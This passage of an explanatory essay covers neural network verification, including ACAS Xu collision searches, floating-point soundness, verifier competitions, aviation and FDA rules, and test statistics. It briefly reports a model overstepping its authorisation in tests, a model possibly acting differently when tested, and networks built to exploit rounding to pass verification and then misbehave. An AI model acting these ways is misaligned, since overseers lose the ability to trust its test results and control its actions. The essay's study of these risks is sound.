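3. Run the networks on those earlier states and keep only the ones where the advice really would have been "weak left". The choice of network depends on the advice before that, so try all five possibilities.
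4. Repeat the procedure from the states that remain.

If the search runs out of states, no encounter can end in that group of collisions. If it reaches a state where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, it has found a complete path from an ordinary start to a collision.

The third step would require infinitely many runs because positions and speeds vary continuously. Bak and Tran therefore analysed a modified system that rounds the state before passing it to a network. They first rounded positions in steps of 500 feet, speeds in steps of 100 feet per second and headings in steps of 1.5 degrees. This gave 4 groups of positions, 11 of the aircraft's own speed, 12 of the intruder's speed and 240 of headings. Combining these with 5 possible earlier pieces of advice and 2 kinds of vertical motion gave 1,267,200 groups.

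The search usually found a collision in less than a minute. Bak and Tran then replayed the encounters on the original networks without rounding, and the aircraft still collided. In one case the system ordered a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the user's aircraft was too slow to get clear. In a more worrying case, the intruder was approaching from behind and the user's aircraft was already moving out of its way when the networks ordered a turn back into the intruder's path.

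Simulation would probably have missed many of these failures. Bak and Tran simulated 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters at constant altitude and found about 17 collisions per batch. When the aircraft's separation in altitude was changing, the average was 0.07, so most batches had no collisions. The user's own aircraft was also fairly slow in every collision the simulations found. With changing altitude separation, none of the 150 million runs produced a collision with the user's aircraft flying faster than 343 feet per second, but the backward search found one at 964 feet per second.

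The method can also prove safety. It checked 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes and ruled out every collision for speeds of the user's own aircraft between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. That proof covers only the system with rounded inputs, and it checks for collisions only once a second. A developer could deploy the rounding step with the networks, so that the deployed system is the one analysed, though this would usually reduce performance slightly.

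These networks compress an early prototype, so the collisions are not evidence about later versions of ACAS Xu. But they do show that proofs about single decisions can fail to cover a system's main purpose, here avoiding collisions.

### A fault in how the inputs describe the world

A better specification could expose a possible cause of one of the collisions. A few seconds before the end of a 159-second encounter, the advice switched from "weak left" to "strong right". At that moment the intruder was passing directly behind the aircraft, and the angle describing its direction jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. Both angles mean the same direction, but the network receives two very different numbers. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the root cause.

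A proof of robustness to small changes would not compare the inputs −180 and 180 degrees, because they lie at opposite ends of the range. A suitable requirement would be that the network must give the same advice at both angles when everything else is equal. Verifiers can already handle some requirements of this type, which compare two runs of one network. Designers could also replace the angle with two coordinates for the intruder's position, which change smoothly as it passes behind the aircraft. Either remedy takes much less work than modelling the flight, but someone has to notice the problem first, and in this case an analysis of the whole flight revealed it.

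### What closed-loop guarantees require

Adding a model of the surroundings extends verification from single decisions to whole flights, but only if the model is right. Small changes to the model can remove the guarantee. *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (2019) analysed a related system that tells pilots to climb or descend, using 175 processor-hours to bound its networks' advice. The method proved that no collision would occur if the pilot's acceleration stayed within assumed limits, but the proof failed when those limits allowed up to half the acceleration due to gravity.

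*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) reports a similar result for a simplified system that advises turns. The proof guaranteed a separation of at least 1,046 feet, but the guarantee failed when the assumptions about how the aircraft move were relaxed slightly. Retraining the networks to warn earlier restored the guarantee but made alerts more frequent. No network can guarantee safety against an intruder that can manoeuvre as well as the user's aircraft, because the intruder can chase it into a collision. A proof therefore has to assume that the intruder won't do so.

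*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) presents a way to prove safety for unlimited time, whereas most closed-loop proofs cover only a limited period. The method starts from a control envelope, a rule that permits a range of actions and comes with a proof that any sequence of permitted actions is safe. A verifier then only has to show that the network always chooses permitted actions.

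Suppose a car is 30 metres behind another that is moving at constant speed, is closing at 10 metres per second, and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop closing. If it accelerates at 2 metres per second squared for the one second until its next decision, it will be 19 metres behind and need 14.4 metres, so the envelope permits this. The envelope forbids accelerating at 5, which would leave the car 17.5 metres behind and needing 22.5. Every permitted action leaves enough room to brake, however long the journey lasts. The argument resembles the induction in the vancomycin proof.

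Teuber and colleagues applied this method to the networks that advise climbing or descending, for intruders in level flight. The networks form eight cases, one for each type of previous advice other than "clear of conflict". The verifier proved the cases that follow "do not climb" and "do not descend" safe in about 20 minutes each. It found the other six unsafe. Listing all the unsafe regions took about 3.7 to 5.5 hours per case, and each case had between 5,259 and 49,428 regions. In one example, a network switched its advice from climbing to descending, which led to a near collision six seconds later. A less complete search with climbing and descending intruders found failures even in the two cases that had been proved safe for level intruders.

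In this method, engineers derive a better specification for single decisions from a proof about motion, and the verifier checks the network against it. Someone must already have a proven envelope, and the resulting requirements are much more complicated than a box of inputs. For the aircraft networks, naively translating the requirements into queries that ordinary verifiers accept could produce up to 39 trillion queries. Teuber and colleagues reduced that number to about 19,000. The largest networks they verified had 270 ReLU units.

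### Copying the table exactly

Some of the networks' failures may come from imperfect copying of the tables they replace. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of the 45 networks with the tables, entry by entry. The networks agreed with the tables on 92 to 99 per cent of the entries that give "clear of conflict", but on only 57 to 70 per cent of those that order a turn. A large part of the table needs no turn, so the average agreement can be high even though the networks often give different advice when a turn is needed, which is when the advice matters most.

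Boniol and colleagues replace the networks with decision diagrams. A decision diagram applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the binary digits of the aircraft's state and merges branches that lead to the same answers. It takes much less memory than the table and gives the same advice for each of the table's nearly 90 million states. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a design that keeps the networks and adds stored table entries, so that the combination also matches the table everywhere. The stored entries use some of the memory that the networks saved.

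Both designs guarantee agreement with the table by construction, but they require a table. Most networks have none, because people usually train a network when they lack a complete list of right answers. A network that agrees with its table can also still be unsafe, because the table may be unsafe. According to Teuber and colleagues, earlier researchers had shown that the original proposal for the ACAS X family was unsafe, so even an exact copy would need an analysis of the whole flight.

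### Proofs about real numbers and networks that round

Even when the specification is right, a proof may concern a slightly different network from the one that runs. Most verifiers analyze the network as if it computed with exact real numbers, but computers usually store numbers in floating-point form, which rounds them to a fixed number of significant digits.

The common 64-bit floating-point format can represent every whole number up to 2⁵³, about nine quadrillion. Just above that, it can represent only every second one, so a computer has to round 2⁵³ + 1 to either 2⁵³ or 2⁵³ + 2. The exact value of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ is 1. If the computer works from left to right and rounds to the nearest number in the usual way, it loses the 1 in the first step and gets 0. If it subtracts 2⁵³ from 2⁵³ first and then adds 1, it gets 1. If it works from left to right but always rounds up, it gets 2.

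Each unit of a network computes a sum of this kind, though usually with less extreme numbers. The order of the additions may depend on the processor, the software library and how many inputs the computer handles at once. Some systems split a sum among parallel processors and combine the parts in whatever order they finish, so even two runs on the same machine can give different results.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes two meanings of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the exact output of the mathematical network, and practically sound if they contain every output that the deployed network can produce. The paper proves that theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness. For example, suppose a verifier computes bounds for the sum above by subtracting first. No rounding occurs, so both bounds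 equal the exact value, 1. A computer that works from left to right returns 0, which is outside the bounds.

If the verifier instead follows the same left-to-right order as the computer, and rounds its lower bounds down and its upper bounds up, it gets bounds of 0 and 2, which contain both the exact value and the computer's result. Szász and colleagues proved that this method works in general when the deployed network always uses one known order. When any order is possible, checking one order is not enough, and choosing it by a simple rule, such as adding the largest numbers first, fails on some inputs. They suspect that finding the order with the most extreme result is NP-hard in general, which would make guaranteed bounds very slow to compute when the order is unpredictable.

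Several researchers, including Jia and Rinard (*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, 2020), Szász and colleagues, and Murray, have deliberately built networks that exploit rounding errors to pass verification and then misbehave in use. A buyer who relies on a proof about a network from an untrusted supplier therefore needs the proof to account for rounding.

For ordinary networks the danger seems much smaller. Murray looked for false certificates from an earlier robustness certifier, which has a formal proof of correctness and does its own calculations exactly. On three normally trained image classifiers, a search found nearby pairs of inputs that contradicted the certificates, but only for certified distances of about two millionths or less. At the usual distances, from 0.141 to 0.3, a search around the test pictures found none. The search was not exhaustive,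 so this is good evidence but not proof.

Rounding can also break a property that a designer has built into a network. In exact arithmetic, the function x/(|x| + 1), known as SoftSign, never falls as x rises, so a designer might use it in a network that has to be monotone. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that it can fall in 32-bit arithmetic. The computer returns 0.9375 for x = 15 but 0.93749994 for x = 15.0000029. Even a drop this small violates the requirement that the output never fall.

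### Three ways to account for rounding

Fixed-point arithmetic avoids much of the problem. It stores every number as a whole multiple of some small step, such as 1/256. Sums of whole numbers are exact in any order as long as they stay within the available range, so the computer gets 1 for the sum above whatever order it adds the terms in. Products still need rounding, but the rounding error is limited, and a verifier can include it in its bounds. The developer must show that no intermediate result is too large for the format. Converting an existing network also changes its weights slightly, so the converted version needs its own proof.

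A second approach is to verify the program that computes the network, including its number formats and the order of its operations. Manino and colleagues tested whether tools for checking ordinary software can do this. They wrote 912 small verification problems in C with known answers, ranging from single functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, eight leading tools gave the right answer in 11 per cent of cases and a wrong one in 3 per cent, so roughly one in five of the verdicts they gave was wrong. The tools could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. Verifying the program would close the gap most directly, but it needs much better tools than existed in 2025.

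Murray's floating-point-aware certificates need less computation. They allow for rounding by requiring a larger gap between the class scores. The method took only milliseconds per input and rejected every certificate that the searches had refuted. It lost few certificates by allowing for rounding, except on the CIFAR-10 classifier, where the developer could recover most of them by measuring rounding errors before deployment. An older tool that also allows for rounding lost most of its certificates on most of the same models.

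The method applies to fairly simple networks whose activation functions cause no rounding, which is true of ReLU but not SoftSign. It also assumes that the hardware follows standard rounding rules. Szász and colleagues expect any practically sound verifier to need strong assumptions about the system that runs the network. A developer who relies on such a proof may therefore have to repeat it after changing the processor or software library, even if the weights stay the same.

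### Wrong answers from verifiers

Verifiers are programs, and they have bugs too. Jia and Rinard mention reports that Reluplex, the verifier used for the original ACAS Xu proofs, occasionally gave incorrect results on large sets of problems. In the 2026 competition, most verifiers gave at least one answer that the organisers rejected.

The competition's rules also used to allow two contradictory answers to count as correct. The organisers check a counterexample by running the network on it, and to allow for rounding they accepted inputs slightly outside the stated range, which in effect widened the range being checked. For example, Network B from the earlier examples returns 3 − 2x for inputs above 1. This reaches zero at x = 1.5, so the output is never negative for inputs from 0 to 1.5. One verifier could correctly prove this, while another could submit x = 1.50005, where the output is −0.0001,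 and have it accepted as a counterexample under an input tolerance of 0.0001.

Ladner and colleagues explain that, for 2026, the organisers required the input of every counterexample to lie exactly within the stated range. They still allow a small tolerance on the output, because a genuine counterexample near the limit may give a slightly different result in the organisers' software. Suppose the output must not be negative, and a verifier submits a counterexample for which the organisers' run returns 0.00003. The verifier receives full points, but the organisers do not use its answer to penalise another tool that reported a proof. They also fixed the version of the software that runs the network, so that anyone can reproduce the verdict. Rounding in that software can still affect how very close cases are classified.

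A user can avoid such cases by requiring a margin, such as an output of at least 0.001 when it only needs to be nonnegative. This protects against small numerical errors but excludes some good networks. For example, Network A would fail because it correctly returns exactly 0 when the input is 0.

The revised rule makes counterexamples more trustworthy but does little for proofs. When tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce a valid counterexample, but a false proof goes unpenalized if no tool finds a counterexample. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. A tool that reported a proof whenever it had found neither a proof nor a counterexample would therefore gain points as long as other tools showed fewer than one in sixteen of those reports to be false.

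### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier could remove much of this uncertainty by writing out its proof for a separate, much simpler program to check. For the claim that network B's output is never negative for inputs between 0 and 1.4, the proof would record the split at 1 and, for each part, the formula for the output and its lower bound. The checker has to confirm that the two parts cover the range, that the formulas match the network's weights, and that the arithmetic is right. The check does not depend on how the verifier found the split, so a mistake in that search could not produce a false proof that passes.

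Such a file would also strengthen larger proofs that depend on a verifier. In the vancomycin proof, for example, the proof assistant could check Marabou's answer instead of assuming it is correct, so an error in the verifier could no longer invalidate the result.

The main drawback is the size of the file. A complete verifier may divide a problem into millions of cases, and the file must include an argument for each one. The checker must also use exact arithmetic or account for every rounding error, which is slower than the calculations current verifiers use.

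A valid proof may describe a different network from the one in use. The certifier that Murray examined was formally verified and calculated exactly, yet it issued false certificates because its proof assumed that the network computes with real numbers rather than floating-point numbers. Checking a proof also does not reveal requirements that nobody wrote down. In Murray's own work, the proof assistant Rocq checked the mathematical theory behind the new certificates, but a separate Python program that was not formally verified issued them in the experiments.

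## What regulators and AI developers accept as evidence about individual models

Regulators decide whether people may use a system that contains a neural network, usually without a proof that covers everything the network does. They accept other evidence instead, and their rules show whether that evidence is about the training pipeline, the trained model or both.

### Frozen models in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approves aircraft and their equipment in the European Union. In March 2024, it published the second issue of a non-binding concept paper on machine learning, which sets out the evidence it expects to ask companies for. It then published a first set of proposed rules in November 2025 and a proposed third issue of the concept paper in June 2026 (EASA, 2026). The proposed third issue also covers reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and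 error, and systems that operate with no human present. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, comments on the proposed rules closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to them in September.

Under the second issue, EASA does not accept models that continue learning in operation. The developer freezes the model after training, which turns its weights into constants. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) reports that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes the same distinction between "learned" and "learning" AI, and that its first approvals will cover only learned AI.

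SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint industry standard, ARP6983/ED-324. The draft covers only models that stay fixed after supervised training (training on labelled examples), according to their 2025 presentation, *ARP6983 / ED-324*. It treats a deployed model as ordinary software, "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. The committee had received about 1,800 comments on an earlier ballot and hoped to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026.

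Both documents also exclude the most dangerous uses. Aviation grades equipment from level A, where a fault could cause a catastrophe, down to level E, where it has no effect on safety. EASA and the draft standard both cover on-board equipment only up to level C. EASA says it does not yet know what evidence would meet some of its objectives at the highest levels. In conventional systems, designers can sometimes assign parts a lower level if independent parts back each other up, but EASA does not allow this inside a component that contains a learned model. One reason to think the restriction wise is that retrained copies of a network share errors, so two copies may fail together.

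EASA sets separate objectives for the training pipeline and the trained model, and a company must meet both. For the pipeline, it must show that training is reproducible and analyse how stable the learning algorithm is. EASA lists random starting weights as a possible source of instability, so this analysis could include retraining experiments like those of D'Amour and colleagues. The company proposes how much variation is acceptable. For the trained model, it must verify that small disturbances, such as sensor noise, do not disrupt the output anywhere in the model's operating range, and that the model keeps working in adverse conditions.

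The approval also does not cover later changes to the model. If the developer rounds or removes weights to save memory, and this affects the model's behaviour, the altered model must be verified again. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that when the processor or software environment changes, the company must analyse which objectives it has to meet again. This is sensible because the same weights can give slightly different outputs on different hardware.

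The FAA's early test case was a small network from Collins Aerospace that suggests efficient cruising altitudes to pilots. It is a level D function, and the pilot can ignore its advice. The company submitted a description of the network and its operating conditions, an account of the data and training, and test results for the trained model. The FAA agreed on how such evidence could satisfy existing rules. Because the network replaced a slower conventional algorithm, it could be tested, like ACAS Xu, against an independent source of right answers, which most learned systems lack.

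### The range a model has to cover

An approval applies within an operational design domain, the set of conditions under which the learned component must work as expected. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), this domain also guides the choice of training data. It resembles the precondition of a specification, but it may include conditions such as "fog" that are hard to express as ranges of pixel values.

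EASA wants tests throughout this domain, including rare combinations at its edges. It also asks for some out-of-distribution cases and for "adversarial" cases, which are designed to make the model fail. These cases can reveal a dangerous response to an unfamiliar input but cannot rule one out, because each covers a single input and nobody can list every input outside the domain.

It is harder to judge whether a neural network has been tested enough than whether conventional software has. Testers of conventional software measure how much of the code their tests have run, and a low figure means that some of the code has never been tried. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that every input to a neural network exercises every unit to some degree, so a single test can give 100 per cent coverage. Testers therefore cannot use the figure to tell which behaviours their tests have reached.

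EASA also asks for a numerical bound on the gap between a model's error in development and its error in operation. Its example is a learning-theory bound that covers every model in a family at once. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too large to be useful for neural networks and suggests that companies derive one from a large separate test set for now. In practice, this replaces a bound for the whole pipeline with a measurement of one trained model. Both kinds of bound assume that the inputs in operation resemble the development data.

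Formal methods play a small part in this evidence. EASA calls them promising for showing robustness but says that, given the state of research at the time, they were limited to "local evaluations", meaning small neighbourhoods of particular inputs. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, an April 2023 study with Collins Aerospace, applied them to a network that estimates how long the bearings in airborne equipment will last. The tools could check the network's stability, robustness and some intended behaviours, but the partners concluded that they still had to scale better. The estimates guide maintenance on the ground, so an error would not necessarily endanger a flight immediately. Verifiers have improved since then, and the best one in the 2026 competition settled every case about some small networks with a similar purpose.

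### Medical devices with permission to change

Since a change in the law in December 2022, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise a predetermined change control plan along with a medical device. The manufacturer may then make the changes that the plan describes, including retraining the model, without a new application for each one. These rules appear to be a counterexample to the idea that each model needs its own approval.

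The FDA's guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into a description of the intended modifications, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Suppose a device detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, and the manufacturer expects clinics to buy a new type of camera. Its plan might allow it to add pictures from that camera to the training data and retrain the network. The FDA would review this procedure before the new model existed.

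The retrained network must still pass several checks before patients encounter it:

- It has to stay within the device's authorised intended use. A network that also began to diagnose glaucoma would need a new application.
- The manufacturer must have collected the new data and trained the network as the protocol prescribes.
- The network has to meet performance criteria that the manufacturer fixed in advance, on test data kept apart from the training data. For the eye device, these might be minimum detection rates for each camera and each group of patients.
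- If it fails, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release that version.

The FDA authorises the procedure once, and the procedure requires the manufacturer to examine every model it produces. The FDA does not review each result before release. This gives the manufacturer more responsibility than a fresh application would, but one version's success still doesn't count as evidence about the next. The law also lets a later applicant compare a new device only with the version the FDA originally cleared or approved, not with one changed under such a plan.

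A plan could in principle require more than tests. If its protocol required a sound verifier to prove that each version met some specification, every version released under the plan would meet it, because the manufacturer would discard any that did not. The FDA would know this in advance without seeing the models, but the assurance would still come from checking each one and would cover only the specification.

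Repeated testing makes it more likely that a substandard model will pass by luck. Suppose a test gives a substandard version a 5 per cent chance of passing. If a manufacturer tries 20 such versions, each on fresh data, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. Reusing the same test data causes another problem, because developers gradually learn what scores well on them. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report on a US National Science Foundation workshop that Rajeev Alur organised, identifies a significant gap in statistical tools for models that manufacturers retrain as new patient data arrive. The workshop's participants also warned that each new patient might lie outside the training distribution, which a good average result over many patients would not reveal.

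### Language models and system cards

Developers have no proof of how large language models behave in general, and no formal statement of what such a proof would have to show. The models are also far too large for current verifiers. Developers instead test each model and describe the results in a system card, which they usually publish when they release the model. A card typically covers the model's dangerous knowledge, its resistance to misuse, its conduct when it works on its own, and the safeguards around it. Developers run the tests again for each major new model.

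OpenAI's decision to shelve the release of GPT-6.1 Astra shows why. The company began releasing the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September 2026, at first to a limited group of organisations (*GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). It planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October, but shelved the release later in September because the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

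OpenAI did not treat its decision to release GPT-6 Astra as sufficient grounds for releasing the next version. This is evidence about what a leading developer relies on in practice, but it is weak evidence about underspecification, because the two models presumably differ in more than a random seed and the changes between them may have caused the problem.

The case also shows that testing can be useful without statistics. If a model oversteps its authority once in a realistic test, the developer knows that it can do so, just as one counterexample shows a verifier that a property doesn't hold. A developer that finds no such case still has to work out how often the model might fail, which is harder.

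### What a run of passed tests establishes

Suppose a model fails each trial with probability p, independently of the others. It then passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence, we look for the failure rate at which a perfect run would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ ln 20/n ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate is at most about 0.3 per cent, and after 10,000 it is at most about 0.03 per cent. Hoeffding's inequality gives a much looser limit of 1.2 per cent for 10,000 trials. A single failure in n trials raises the rule-of-three limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

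A low limit on the failure rate can still allow many failures when a model has many users. At a rate of 0.03 per cent, a service that answers 100 million requests a day could fail 30,000 times a day. At the same rate, someone trying to make the model fail would have a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 10,000 independent attempts. A skilled attacker may need fewer, because they do not choose attempts at random.

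Showing that a failure is very rare can take an impractical number of tests. By convention, a fault that could cause the loss of an airliner must occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Supporting that figure by testing alone would take 3 billion hours without such a fault, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft. Engineers of conventional systems argue for such low rates from the system's design and the known reliability of its parts. They can still do this for the equipment around a learned model, but not for the model's weights, which nobody designed.

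The rule also requires independent trials, and trials in language model tests often are not independent. A developer may write 10 scenarios and produce 100 variants of each by changing names and details. If the variants of each scenario always succeed or fail together, the 1,000 trials give only as much information as 10, and the upper limit is about 26 per cent instead of 0.3 per cent.

Like any held-out score, the limit applies only to the distribution of situations that the developer sampled. For a language model, that distribution is hard even to describe. Users bring new tasks, connect the model to new tools and hold much longer conversations than those in the tests. A model that could distinguish tests from real use might also behave differently in each, and more tests of the same kind would not reveal the difference.

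### Whether such models can be certified

Landgrebe (2022), in *Certifiable AI*, argues that no one can explain how a large learned model turns an input into an output. By an explanation he means a causal account as exact, or nearly as exact, as the equations of physics, and he thinks these models have too many interacting terms for that. In his view, methods presented as explaining networks, such as heat maps of the pixels that influenced a decision, give only interpretations that help people form a subjective impression, and they are futile as a route to safe use. He proposes hybrid systems that combine statistical learning with formal logic and with ontologies, which are formal descriptions of the things in a field and the relations between them. Developers would specify, build and test such a system so that it could be certified.

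Landgrebe is persuasive about models with billions of parameters, for which no complete causal account exists, but a guarantee does not always need one. Verifiers proved properties of the ACAS Xu networks by working through the arithmetic, without explaining why the networks give the advice they do. Interpretations can also expose faults that anyone can confirm. In one of Landgrebe's examples, heat maps suggested that a classifier recognised horses by a note printed on the pictures. When researchers moved the note to a picture of a car, the classifier labelled the car a horse.

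Seshia and colleagues think it may be possible to verify systems with learned parts, and they examine what that would require. A verifier needs a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property to prove. A language model's weights describe the system exactly, but the description is unmanageably large. The environment includes anything a user might type, and few of the important properties have been stated formally. Seshia and colleagues propose specifying the whole system instead of the learned part, which helps with some of these problems. A developer who can't define a good answer can still require that an assistant never delete files outside one folder, and can enforce this with ordinary software that checks each command. The guarantee then depends on the checking software and covers only harm done through the commands it checks.

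If a system continues to learn, verification has to account for every future change in the model, or engineers have to repeat it as the model changes. Aviation regulators avoid this problem by requiring the model to be frozen. The FDA's plans call for repeated verification, but with tests instead of proofs.

*Science of Safe AI* came out of a workshop whose participants were from both sides of this divide. They found that testing gives no formal guarantees, while formal verification does but scales badly and often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning. Statistical verification suits uncertain systems better, but its guarantees are only probabilistic. Monitoring a system in use is of limited help because usually nobody knows the right answer at the time. Among other research directions, they propose a specification language that can combine absolute and statistical requirements.

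The two kinds of guarantee can support each other. Suppose a verifier proves that a car's braking controller is safe whenever the camera system's estimate of the distance ahead is wrong by less than 2 metres. No verifier can prove that the camera system is always this accurate, so engineers test it on 3,000 independent scenes and find no error of 2 metres or more. By the rule of three, such errors occur in at most about 0.1 per cent of scenes like those tested. The braking can be unsafe only when such an error occurs, so it is unsafe in at most about 0.1 per cent of those scenes too. Seshia and colleagues recommend carrying uncertainty through a system in this way.

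The combined guarantee covers the controller's worst case but relies on a statistical estimate of the camera's errors, and it weakens quickly as the car makes more braking decisions. Over a journey with 1,000 decisions, the upper limit on the probability of at least one failure is 1,000 × 0.1 per cent, or 100 per cent, which rules nothing out. To lower that limit to 1 per cent, the engineers would need about 300,000 independent scenes without a large camera error, all drawn from the conditions in which people will drive the car.
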